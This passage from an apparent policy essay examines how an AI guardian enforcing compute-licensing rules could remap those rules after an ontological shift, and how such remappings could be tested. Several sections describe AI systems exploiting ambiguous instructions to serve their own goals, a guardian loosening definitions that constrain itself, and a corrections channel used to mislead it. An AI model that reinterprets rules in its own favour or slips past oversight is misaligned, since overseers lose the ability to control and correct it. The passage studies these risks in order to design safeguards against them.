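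A commenter on the entry objects that much of the difficulty in the diamond example is artificial, because the designers write the goal directly in terms of a fixed list of objects. The commenter argues that an AI that had learned its concepts from experience could use the same learning process again when its model of physics changed. This is a good reply for systems built on language models, which learned what "training run" means from large amounts of text. Relearning could let such a system keep using the term, but it wouldn't guarantee that the system would apply it to the fleet as the authorising body would want.

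The problem also takes more than one form. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates changes in a model's level of detail, such as the move from atoms to subatomic particles, from changes in context, where the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings change what a category signifies. A pointing finger, for instance, is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. The fleet is closer to a change in context. Its chips perform the same kinds of operations as before, but the relationship between learning and use has changed, so a finer description of those operations would not help. Pärnpuu noted that the problem was not yet a practical one, since programmers could redesign a system by hand whenever its model changed. A guardian can still do this, though it causes a delay.

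### From a corridor of four cells to one of five

De Blanc tried to make the translation automatic. Suppose the AI has a rule *U* that scores every state in its old model, and its new model has different states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The AI can then score a new state by averaging the *U* scores of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

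To choose φ, De Blanc also constructs a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps. If the AI translates a new state into old states, predicts the effect of an action in the old model, and translates the result back, the answer should match the new model's direct prediction. If *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the tables of transition probabilities for one action in the old and new models, then φ⁻¹*T*₀φ should be close to *T*₁, and φ*T*₁φ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀. The two models should also predict similar observations after translation. He measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

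His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between them. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of his search is below. Each column shows which old cells a new cell corresponds to.

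| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal carries over perfectly. New cell 5 corresponds to the old right end with probability 1, and no other cell corresponds to it, so the agent should walk to the new right end, as most people would expect.

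De Blanc did not consider prohibitions, so this example extends his. Suppose a guardian has to keep a robot out of old cell 3. By his matrix, the ban certainly covers new cell 4. But new cell 3 matches the forbidden cell with probability 0.496, so someone has to set a cut-off. If the guardian blocks the robot only where a match is more likely than not, a robot that starts at the left end may walk as far as new cell 3. If the guardian blocks any match above 10%, the robot has to stop at new cell 2. Neither model of the corridor provides a basis for choosing between these cut-offs.

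"More likely than not" is an especially bad choice here. De Blanc's criterion treats left and right alike, so reversing his two maps from left to right produces another pair with the same score. In the reversed pair, new cell 3 matches old cell 3 with probability 0.503, so the guardian would block it. The search could have returned either pair, depending on its random starting values.

Knowing the reason for the ban would help the drafter of a remapping more than a better search would. If the authorising body wanted to protect a fragile instrument beside the right-hand end, banning new cell 4 is enough. If it was worried about a vent in the floor, the vent could be in new cell 3 or new cell 4, and someone has to check. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so his method cannot take account of a recorded purpose, which the drafter needs in these cases.

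De Blanc's search also found several local optima, meaning maps that no small adjustment could improve even though a better one existed, in an example with only nine cells in total. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it is not computationally practical for large models, so a real guardian would need a cruder search over a vastly larger space. Two honest engineers could each run such a search and get different rules. An authorising body relying on it would have to decide in advance how many runs to make and what to do when good maps differ on a ban.

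De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of possible models, so that the translation to each is complete before anyone switches the agent on. People could then inspect the awkward cases while nobody had a stake in them. But this only helps with models that someone thought to include, and the fleet is a problem because nobody anticipated it.

He also considers defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever theory the agent adopts. Similarly, a rule about a computing centre's electricity meter would still apply however people's thinking about training changed. He rejects sensor-based goals because a reading is only a stand-in for what people care about, and an agent may learn to manipulate it, just as a computing centre's operator could manipulate the meter.

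### Concepts that survive a change of theory

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more general result about which concepts can survive a change of model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with entirely different hidden, or latent, variables. The paper gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, and so can be calculated from it, whatever variable he uses.

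Alice's variable has to meet two conditions. Mediation means that once she knows the variable's value, learning about *X*₁ gives her no further information about *X*₂. Redundancy means that either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to determine the variable. The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any region, and once a physicist knows the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about their motion in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

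Their theorem assumes that the agents agree in their predictions and that each agent's variable satisfies mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because it means that both parts contain the information in Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must include any information that the parts share. It is also necessary because Bob could choose either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice's guarantee holds for every choice only if her variable is a function of each.

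The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The majority is usually the same in both batches, so redundancy nearly holds, with an error of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits, where complete uncertainty between heads and tails would be one bit.

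Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether a concept is likely to carry over into future theories. The drafter of a specification could try the same check on each important term. For an AI model's skill at some task, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be its scores on two long tests, one in January and one in June. If the model is frozen, either test gives nearly the same estimate of its skill, and someone who knows the skill learns almost nothing about the June score from the January one. Skill is then approximately a natural latent, and any future theory that explains both scores must contain it. The fleet keeps learning between the two tests, so its January score no longer determines its skill in June, and redundancy fails. From this check, the drafter would have learned that talk of "the model" that a run produces depends on the weights staying fixed.

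The theorem's premise that the old and new theories agree about observations is hard to meet, because a new theory often wins acceptance by predicting something the old one got wrong. The guardian's old world model implies that a deployed system will perform the same in June as it did in January, while its new one implies that the fleet will improve. The two models differ on exactly the observations that made a remapping necessary, so the theorem provides no guarantee in this case.

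Wentworth and Lorell anticipate part of this objection. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question and may disagree about everything else. A new theory usually keeps the successful predictions of the old one, as general relativity reproduces Newton's results where gravity is weak and speeds are low. The old and new guardians will still agree about frozen models, so concepts that apply to frozen models can carry over. The case where the agents agree only approximately is less settled. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but small differences in the predictions themselves can break it. A variant based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, handles such differences better.

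These replies support translation on shared cases, which any honest remapping has to get right anyway, but they offer little evidence about residual cases. The theorem is also about concepts, not what a rule requires. Even a perfect translation of "operation" would not settle which of the two ways of counting the fleet's operations to use, because both totals can be computed from the same log. The argument from a unique translation therefore fails in the cases where remapping authority matters most.

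### How language models read rules in unforeseen cases

For residual cases a guardian would need something closer to legal judgement, and today it would probably get this from a language model. The most favourable evidence for using one comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real agreements, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and language models to predict what it said. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Experienced lawyers correctly predicted 59% of the hidden clauses, and the models 88%. Models with different training consistently gave the same answers, even when the prompts were worded differently.

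The models did more than recite standard terms, since their predictions changed when Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other parts of a contract to favour the opposite side. Still, Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work, and accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual. A specification for a new technology has few precedents, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. The experiment could also check each prediction against the hidden clause, but no such answer exists for continuous learners, because the people who wrote the training-run rule never decided anything about them. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models can often predict what the parties would have written about a matter they overlooked, at least when the parties did not deliberately leave it open. That may well be true, but their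 experiment could not test it.

Models agree much less when the rules are broad principles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. One of the five most disputed rules required an AI to be flexible and clearly prefer human control, which is uncomfortably similar to what a guardian would have to interpret. All five models tended to read rules broadly, but to a degree that varied by rule.

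These models had 27 to 70 billion parameters and were well behind the best current ones, but stronger models have disagreed too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three leading models of the time to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle. The researchers had built their scenarios to force a choice between values, so the models would presumably agree more on everyday cases, but residual cases are more like the forced choices.

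The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that small changes in the question shifted models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal words, and that these judgements correlated poorly with those of native speakers. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and that their judgements correlate to some extent with human ones, but that they still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

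Telling the models how to interpret a rule makes them more consistent. He et al. took their five most disputed rules and tried twelve strategies borrowed from legal practice, such as reading the text narrowly or following its purpose. Models generally disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy, although some strategies worked for one rule and not for another. An authorising body could therefore reduce the guardian's discretion by naming a strategy in the specification, but "follow the purpose" will not help much if the purpose itself is in dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that telling human judges to decide by a theory of justice is empty unless people agree on what justice means.

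Consistency does not prove correctness, however. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same answers to a mock Thai bar exam under the official marking rules. Where the rules were clear, people and models gave similar marks. But the rules did not settle how to mark an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of ten, while the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range. None marked as strictly as the third examiner, and more capable models came no closer to doing so.

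That study used only fifteen answers, and all the disagreement came from one question, but it still gives a reason for caution about panels of AI systems. If ten models all conclude that the fleet needs no licence, they may have missed a reading that a third of qualified people would defend. A guardian that compares plausible readings to check whether a term has failed would also miss the failure, because the models it consults would all give the same reading.

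Remapping can also fail on shared cases, because the remapper has to know what the old rule required, and models have trouble keeping an old rule separate from its replacement. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that nine model configurations all scored above 70% on cases under the current version of a law but below 25% on cases under an earlier version. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the earlier law. A guardian that already uses the new categories might therefore misreport the old verdicts and then conclude in good faith that its new wording reproduces them. Its operator should take those verdicts from logs made at the time or from a preserved copy of the old guardian.

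### A guardian that defines its own limits

A guardian with remapping authority would write the rules that it enforces, and some of those rules may apply to the guardian itself. If it updates its own weights as it encounters new kinds of AI system, it is a continuous learner too, and a wording that exempts the fleet may also exempt the guardian. A conflict can also arise if the developer trained the guardian to avoid complaints about wrongly blocked jobs, since a loose definition of "training run" will bring fewer complaints. Both problems require only that the guardian have a goal that one reading serves better than another, even if that goal has nothing to do with power or freedom.

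*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models noticed the ambiguity and chose the reading that served their own goal, and those that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict. Because the researchers supplied the conflicting goals, the experiment does not show how often a deployed AI system would have one. It does suggest that the skill a system needs to remap its specification, seeing every way to read a rule, also helps it exploit loopholes.

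People who remap rules also have interests, as the fleet's operator and the FCC do. An AI system has some advantages as an interpreter. Before giving it any authority, its operator can test it on thousands of invented disputes, then switch which side benefits and see whether its verdicts change. Nobody can test a judge this way. If engineers find a bias, they may be able to remove it, and they can keep a complete record of what the system received and produced.

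These advantages weaken the claim that a conflict of interest alone should disqualify an AI system. It matters more how easily other people can discover and correct a bad interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a language model settles a term that has several legitimate meanings. It gives the example of an Iowa school district that asked ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", because a new law had banned such books. Any official would also have to settle on a meaning, but many people consult the same few models, so one interpretation spreads widely, and users tend to treat a confident answer as final. Institutions that interpret rules usually have named decision-makers, recorded reasons and a way to appeal, but a model's answer often comes with none of these.

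A guardian's developer could require it to give reasons for its decisions and let people appeal them, but it would be harder to make the appeal independent if the guardian also decided the appeal. Someone who objects that "training run" should cover the fleet would be appealing to the same system that had just concluded the opposite, and whatever led it to that conclusion might also lead it to reject the objection. Human courts avoid this by sending appeals to different judges, but a second copy of the same model would not be independent in the way a different judge is.

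*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), an early proposal for an AI guardian, ran into this problem. It described an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. The AI would block dangerous technologies and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel returned to the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its original goals and a mandate to be "open-minded toward suggestions by intelligent, thoughtful humans" that it might be misinterpreting them.

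This instruction requires the Nanny to listen but leaves it the final decision. The Nanny would judge whether a suggestion was sound, and perhaps also who counted as thoughtful. The ban on changing its goals would not constrain it much either, since it could reinterpret what a goal requires without changing the wording. Goertzel conceded that the Nanny might misread the instruction to be open-minded, and then misread everything else without being open to correction. He thought the plan could still be better than the alternatives, and he wanted people to gain experience with such a system before giving it much power.

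Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the proposal on LessWrong, an online forum, where the commenter jimrandomh made two objections that apply to any guardian. First, a ban on self-modification does not keep an AI's values stable, because the definitions it uses to make sense of the world can change while its goals stay as written. Second, a channel for corrections is also a "security hole", because it is very hard to accept changes from wrong interpretations to right ones without also accepting the reverse. The fleet's operator, for example, would have an incentive to tell the guardian that it had misunderstood "training run". The commenter thought the channel might work if only a small group of trusted people could use it, which would give those people the authority to remap the specification.

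According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI, meaning one that reliably benefits humanity. If they are right, before people could trust a Nanny to restate its own limits, they would need much the same assurance about it that it was supposed to provide about other systems.

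### Full authority, proposals and advice

An authorising body can use a guardian's abilities without giving it the final decision. If the guardian has full authority, it adopts a new wording and enforces it at once. If it may only propose, it drafts the wording, and a person with remapping authority must approve the draft before it takes effect. If it may only advise, it supplies measurements, comparisons and a list of unclear cases, and people write the wording.

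The guardian could freeze the fleet's weights during human review, which weakens speed as the best argument for full authority. Without a freeze, three months of review would let the fleet perform another 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly the whole limit. Full authority makes more sense for the many small changes that never reach a residual case, such as a new type of chip that might report its operations in a different format. Arbital suggests that programmers could keep up with an AI's changing representations if most updates left certain levels intact or came with a defined relation between old and new. A guardian could make such routine changes itself, provided that every plausible reading of the rule gave the same verdicts before and after, and that people could add readings to the list.

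If the guardian can only propose a new specification, people still make the decision, but the guardian has considerable influence over it. Busy reviewers tend to accept a competent draft, and reviewers who do not understand the new concepts may have little choice but to accept it. A guardian biased towards the one-per-cent count could submit three careful drafts that all relied on it. The authorising body should therefore require at least two drafts that agree on every settled case and disagree on the main residual case, each with a plain statement of when the fleet would need a licence. A model from a different developer could write the rival draft, but at least one alternative should come from a person because models can share a blind spot, as the Thai exam study suggests. The reviewers' preferred draft would still have to pass an independent test before it took effect.

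The authorising body also has to decide which AI system does the drafting, because an operator could otherwise try several and present the draft that suits it best. Arbel and Hoffman recommend that parties to a contract choose a model in advance, in a "Choice of Model" clause. A specification could do the same, but a model that predates the new technology may not understand it, and a later version may interpret rules differently. A reasonable compromise would be to name an independent body that chooses the model after a category stops fitting and before any draft exists.

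Advice leaves people with the most control, but they also have to understand the most to use it. In the corridor, an adviser would report that new cell 3 matches the forbidden cell with probability 0.496, that an equally good map gives 0.503, and that the answer depends on why somebody banned the old cell, and people would then choose. Advisers can still steer a decision by leaving things out, so the drafters need access to the logs and to a second adviser. If nobody can follow the new concepts at all, the drafters will end up copying the advice. It would then be better for the system to propose the new specification openly, so that everyone could see who wrote it. People may still be able to judge a rule by its results, such as how long a system can grow more capable before anyone outside the company examines it.

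Letting the guardian propose new wording but not adopt it looks like the best default for residual cases, because it uses what the guardian knows and leaves a person responsible for the choice. If the wording would also govern the guardian, the guardian should only advise, and another system should draft whatever people cannot draft alone.

Even a guardian that only proposes or advises has to know whom to address. Arbital notes that an AI instructed to consult its programmers may lose track of what a programmer is when its ontology changes. In a more ordinary case, the specification might name "the licensing board", and ten years later the government has merged the board with another agency whose staff delegate most decisions to AI assistants. A digital signature would avoid part of the problem, since the guardian could check that an approval was signed with the right cryptographic key without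 having to recognise a board. It would not show that the right people still held the key, so the authorising body would need rules for passing it on.

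## Testing a proposed remapping before it takes effect

A valid signature shows who approved a new wording, but the signers may not know all its consequences. Testers can find many of them before the wording takes effect, and it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. Testers first replay past decisions under the new wording, then look separately at the cases that the guardian used to block. A second team translates the old rule without seeing the draft. Someone then searches for cases that the new wording would release, and finally the guardian runs both versions side by side on new cases. The drafter should not be the tester, and the authorising body should publish the criteria for passing before anyone sees a result.

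### Replaying old decisions

A tester replays a decision by describing the old case in the new terms, applying the new wording and comparing the verdict with the one in the log. The description is often the hard part. Restatement A counts the learning done by a system's ancestors over twelve months, so a log that gives only the size of each run is not enough. The tester also needs to know when each run took place and which model it started from. For blocked runs, the archive holds only a plan. If the tester cannot describe a case in the new terms, they should list it as untested, because leaving it out would make the draft look better than it is.

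Suppose the guardian's archive holds 400 decisions, of which 360 allowed a job and 40 blocked one. A tester replays them all under restatement C, which raises the limit to 10²⁷ operations. The 360 allowed jobs still pass. Of the 40 blocked jobs, 32 also exceed the new limit, but the other eight fall between the old and new limits, so C allows them.

| Old verdict | Cases | Same verdict under C | Changed verdict under C |
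|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 360 | 360 (100%) | 0 |
| Blocked | 40 | 32 (80%) | 8 (20%) |
| All | 400 | 392 (98%) | 8 (2%) |

The drafter of wording C could truthfully report that it keeps 98% of past verdicts, even though it releases a fifth of the jobs that the guardian existed to stop. The overall figure is high because blocks are rare. A wording that released all 40 blocked jobs would still keep 90% of the verdicts, and if the guardian had blocked only one job in a hundred, abolishing the rule would keep 99%. A tester should therefore always report the blocked cases separately.

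The eight releases may be good policy, but each is a departure that the drafter should have listed, whatever the percentage.

### What a clean replay leaves open

Suppose a different wording releases none of the 40 blocked jobs. If its true release rate for such jobs is *r*, the chance of seeing no releases in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 40 cases, this chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 7%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. To lower that bound to 1%, the tester needs about 299 blocked cases with no releases.

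Doctors have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, recommends a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the risk could still be as high as 3/*n* if nothing went wrong in *n* patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, so small archives provide only weak evidence about each kind of job. If only five of the 40 blocked jobs involved models for biology, finding no releases among those five is still consistent with a release rate of up to 45%.

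These bounds also assume that the archive resembles the cases the new wording will apply to. If every blocked job in the archive had been larger than 10²⁷ operations, C would have scored 40 out of 40. When a drug trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should use all the information they have instead of starting from a deliberately uninformative assumption. A tester who has read C knows that it releases everything between the two limits, and should not change that opinion because a sample shows no errors.

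If an archive contains every block the guardian ever made, a clean replay establishes what the new wording would have done in the past. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that a count of zero means more when the sample is nearly the whole population. The remaining doubt is about future jobs, some of which developers will design with the new wording in front of them. Drafters may also adjust a wording until it fits the archive. Holding back half of the blocked cases guards against that, but a clean result on 20 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

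A larger archive would not help with residual cases, because the log has no trustworthy verdicts on them. Past cases test only continuity with earlier verdicts, and restatement B, for example, can preserve every one of those verdicts and still exempt the fleet.

The tester can at least invent residual cases and ask people who know the recorded purpose, but have not seen any draft, how they would decide each case. If nearly all would send the fleet for review and the draft does not require it, something is wrong with the draft. If they disagree, the authorising body chooses.

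### A second translation and a hostile search

For the independent translation, a second team receives the old rule, its recorded purpose and the new world model, but not the first team's draft. The tester then applies both drafts to the same large set of cases. Suppose the teams count the fleet's operations differently and both drafts pass the replay. Comparing the drafts still shows that the verdict on the fleet depends on how each team chose to count. A single translation can hide this, just as one run of de Blanc's search in the corridor did not reveal that an equally good map existed.

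Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the teams may have trained at the same laboratory, consulted the same adviser or used the same language model. The tester should record what the teams had in common before opening the drafts.

Replay tests only the cases that happened to arise, while a search looks for the worst ones. When a rule consists of numbers, a constraint solver (a program that finds values meeting set conditions) can look for any job that the old wording blocks and the new one allows. For C it would find a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations almost immediately, without any archive. For A it would find the long, slow run that stays under the twelve-month count. When a wording includes terms that need judgement, people or AI models have to invent the cases. It would make sense to pay them for each such case they find, and to invite the operator's competitors,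 who have a reason to look hard. If a solver covers every possibility and finds nothing, it has proved that the new wording allows no job the old one blocked, but when people find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good they are at finding loopholes.

Residual cases need a different search, because they have no old verdict to change. The tester can ask how much learning a system could do without ever needing a licence. Under B, the amount is unlimited. The narrower version of A, which applies the twelve-month count only to systems that learn in use, does much better but still has a gap. A fleet that ran at a quarter of the usual speed, 2.5 × 10²³ operations a day, would perform about 9.1 × 10²⁵ in any twelve months and stay just below the limit for ever. After ten years it would have learned from 9.1 × 10²⁶ operations, nine times the limit, with no outside review. The authorising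 body should know about this gap before it approves the wording. It might accept the gap, on the view that slow learning gives people time to notice trouble, or it might add a lifetime total.

### Running both versions side by side

In a parallel run, the old wording still applies to every case it covers, and the interim rule covers the fleet. The guardian also judges each job under the new wording, but only records the result. Staff then examine every disagreement. This is the slowest test, but it can reveal practical problems that don't show up in an archive, such as operators describing their jobs in ways the drafters did not anticipate. It reveals little about rare events. If the guardian took two years to accumulate its 40 blocks, it would need about 15 years to reach 299. Operators also know about the trial and may behave better during it than they will later.

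*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) formalizes such a trial. An AI system that nobody has to trust proposes revisions, and a fixed program called the governor decides whether to admit them. Each specification requires that whenever a trigger occurs, a response follows within a time window with at least a given probability. For example, a hospital rule may require staff to document an intervention within a set time after an alarm for low blood oxygen. If the ward's staffing or sensors change, staff may start to break the rule constantly, and nobody can tell from the monitor alone whether the rule no longer fits the ward or patients are getting worse care.

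Before deployment, the designer divides the trigger and the response into protected and adaptable parts. An event counts as a trigger if it fits either the protected description or the adaptable one, but a response counts only if it satisfies both. The proposer may change one adaptable part at a time, and may also move the time window and the required probability within limits the designer has fixed. After any number of revisions, every protected trigger still creates a duty, and every response that counts still includes the protected response. This follows logically from the rules, even if the proposer is incompetent or hostile. If the designer had protected the trigger "unlicensed run of 10²⁶ operations or more", the governor would reject C without collecting any data.

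If a revision stays within these limits, the governor tests it while the old version remains in force. A detector may have prompted the proposal by detecting a fall in the success rate, but the governor does not count that fall as evidence for the revision. It counts only events that occur after it selects the revision. The proposer chose the revision partly because it fitted earlier events, so those events would make it look better than it is.

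After *q* completed cases with an observed success rate of *p̂*, the governor calculates a cautious estimate of the true rate:

*p̂* − √(ln(1/δ_q) / 2*q*), where δ_q = 6δ/(π²*q*²)

Here δ is the chance of error that the designer accepts for this sample. The allowances δ_q add up to δ over all possible sample sizes, so the governor can check after every case without raising the chance of error above δ. The governor admits the revision once the cautious estimate reaches the required rate, both for all triggers together and for the protected triggers alone. The designer also divides a lifetime allowance among successive revisions, for instance by halving δ each time. This limits the chance of ever admitting a revision whose true success rate during its trial was too low.

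The separate check on protected triggers addresses what Lanotte calls masked core failure. If protected triggers make up a share *w* of the total, the overall success rate is *w* times their success rate plus (1 − *w*) times the rate for everything else. In the archive of 400 decisions, blocked cases were a tenth of the total, and C kept 80% of those verdicts and all the others, so its overall rate was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98.

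### What the simulations found

Lanotte tested the scheme on synthetic data with a required success rate of 90%. The proposer was a statistical model, trained beforehand, that ranked revisions by predicted overall success and had no access to the protected rate. Because it was not built to cheat, any harm came from optimising predicted overall success.

The first experiment tested whether fresh evidence and the correction for repeated checks were worth the effort. Over 1,000 simulated trials at each success rate, adopting the proposal immediately let through every revision, including those with true rates of 89% and 89.9%. An ordinary statistical test, wrongly repeated after each new case, admitted 56 of the 1,000 revisions at 89% and 190 at 89.9%. Lanotte's bound admitted none at either rate. It admitted every revision with a true rate of 98%, but needed a median of 1,461 cases. An exact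 test with the same correction needed 240, but it assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to succeed.

In the second experiment, under the proposed revision, responses to protected triggers always failed and all other responses succeeded. A governor that checked only the overall rate admitted this revision in all 200 runs when protected triggers made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, and in 167 of 200 runs when they made up 7%. A governor that made both checks never admitted it.

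The stricter governor can also block good revisions for a long time. When protected triggers were a fifth of the total and succeeded 92% of the time, which is good enough, it never admitted the revision in 100 runs of 150,000 events each. At a 95% success rate, it admitted the revision in every run, after a median of 4,177 protected cases.

The third experiment let the proposer revise the specification repeatedly while success on protected triggers fell in stages from 99% to 55%. In 27 of 100 simulated histories, the governor with only the overall check admitted at least one revision while the protected rate was below the requirement. The governor with both checks never did. It also admitted fewer revisions, an average of 2.68 per history compared with 4.82.

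Lanotte then simulated a ward with 30,000 alarms, about a tenth of them critical. The proposed revision gave staff up to eight time units to respond instead of three. Staff met the longer deadline for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The overall check alone would have accepted the revision after 3,321 cases, but the double check never accepted it. Running both versions took about three times as long as running one, though still less than a microsecond per event. Lanotte chose the probabilities rather than taking them from patient records.

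Most of these results follow from the formula for the overall rate, so they illustrate the danger more than they measure how often it occurs. The figures on delay are more useful to a designer. Even with no failures, the governor needs 928 protected cases to certify a rate of 90% under Lanotte's settings. If one trigger in a hundred is protected, it must wait for about 92,800 triggers. A single test with its sample size fixed in advance would need only 42 flawless protected cases for the same confidence, if the cases were independent and the rate constant. An authorising body that can commit to checking the results only once would therefore save a great deal of time.

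### Jobs that straddle the change

A new wording may take effect while earlier jobs are still running. In Lanotte's scheme, each obligation keeps the version under which it arose. Suppose staff have eight time units to respond when an alarm sounds, and a nurse intervenes after six. The nurse has met the obligation even if the limit dropped to three in the meantime. If the current version governed everything unfinished, whether the nurse met the obligation would depend on when somebody else adopted a revision. Lanotte also needs obligations to keep their original version for a statistical reason, because a specification's success rate is hard even to define if later revisions can change the outcomes.

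This works well for ordinary training. A laboratory that starts a three-month run the day before a new wording takes effect finishes it under the old one. But the approach depends on every obligation ending, which Lanotte guarantees by allowing only finite time windows. The fleet's training never ends, so if the date it entered service determined which wording applied, it would stay under the old one forever. So would any other system that an operator rushed into service before the change.

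The authorising body could treat each month of the fleet's operation as a new obligation under whichever version is then in force. It would still have to say whether earlier learning counts towards the total. If the new wording takes effect on day 90, when the fleet has performed 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the operator needs a licence ten days later if those operations count, or 100 days later if the total restarts from zero. Lanotte's formulas cover only what happens after each trigger, so they don't show how to handle a total taken over the past year.

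### Protected terms that stop applying

The scheme's main assumption is that the protected terms still mean something after the shift. The proposer can combine terms from a fixed vocabulary in new ways but cannot add any, and nobody revises the protected parts. Lanotte states that all the guarantees are relative to the parts the designer supplied, but an ontological shift can make those parts meaningless.

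If the protected trigger is an unlicensed "training run" and such runs no longer occur, the governor never accepts a revision, because it requires at least one protected case. That is safer than the empty proof of compliance described earlier, but it leaves the old specification in force with nothing to apply to. The result is worse if ordinary training continues alongside the fleet, because the protected sample then fills up with ordinary runs, and a wording with B's exemption for continuous learners could pass both checks without anyone having considered the fleet.

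The governor also needs to observe within a limited time whether each response succeeded. It can check the record for an intervention after an alarm, but whether a fleet should have had outside review may become clear only years later, or never. The success rate also measures how often people meet the specification, so a looser specification scores better. Only the protected parts and the designer's limits prevent the proposer from loosening the specification to raise the score.

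Even where the terms hold up, a certificate covers only the trial. Two wards could produce identical records until adoption and then diverge, and no test on those records could tell them apart. The governor also tries only one revision per version, so a revision that never gathers enough support blocks all later ones unless the designer has set aside error allowances for further attempts.

The scheme therefore seems most useful after a remapping, once someone with remapping authority has restated the protected terms by other means. A governor could then supervise an AI system's smaller adjustments to time limits and thresholds. Several of the scheme's features are also worth copying in the remapping itself, particularly the fresh evidence and the separate check on the cases that matter most.

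### The kilogram

In 2019, scientists redefined the kilogram while trying to keep the size of the unit the same, and the test for this remapping was published. People could still weigh things under the old definition, so it had not failed in the way that "training run" fails. The case is therefore an analogy for testing a remapping, but not for ontological shift.

Until then, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a single metal cylinder kept near Paris. *The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes* explains that the prototype had drifted relative to its official copies. Under the old definition, scientists could say only that the copies had gained mass, not that the prototype had lost it. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, from quantum physics, and laboratories derive mass from it. They do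 this either with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, or by adding up the masses of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

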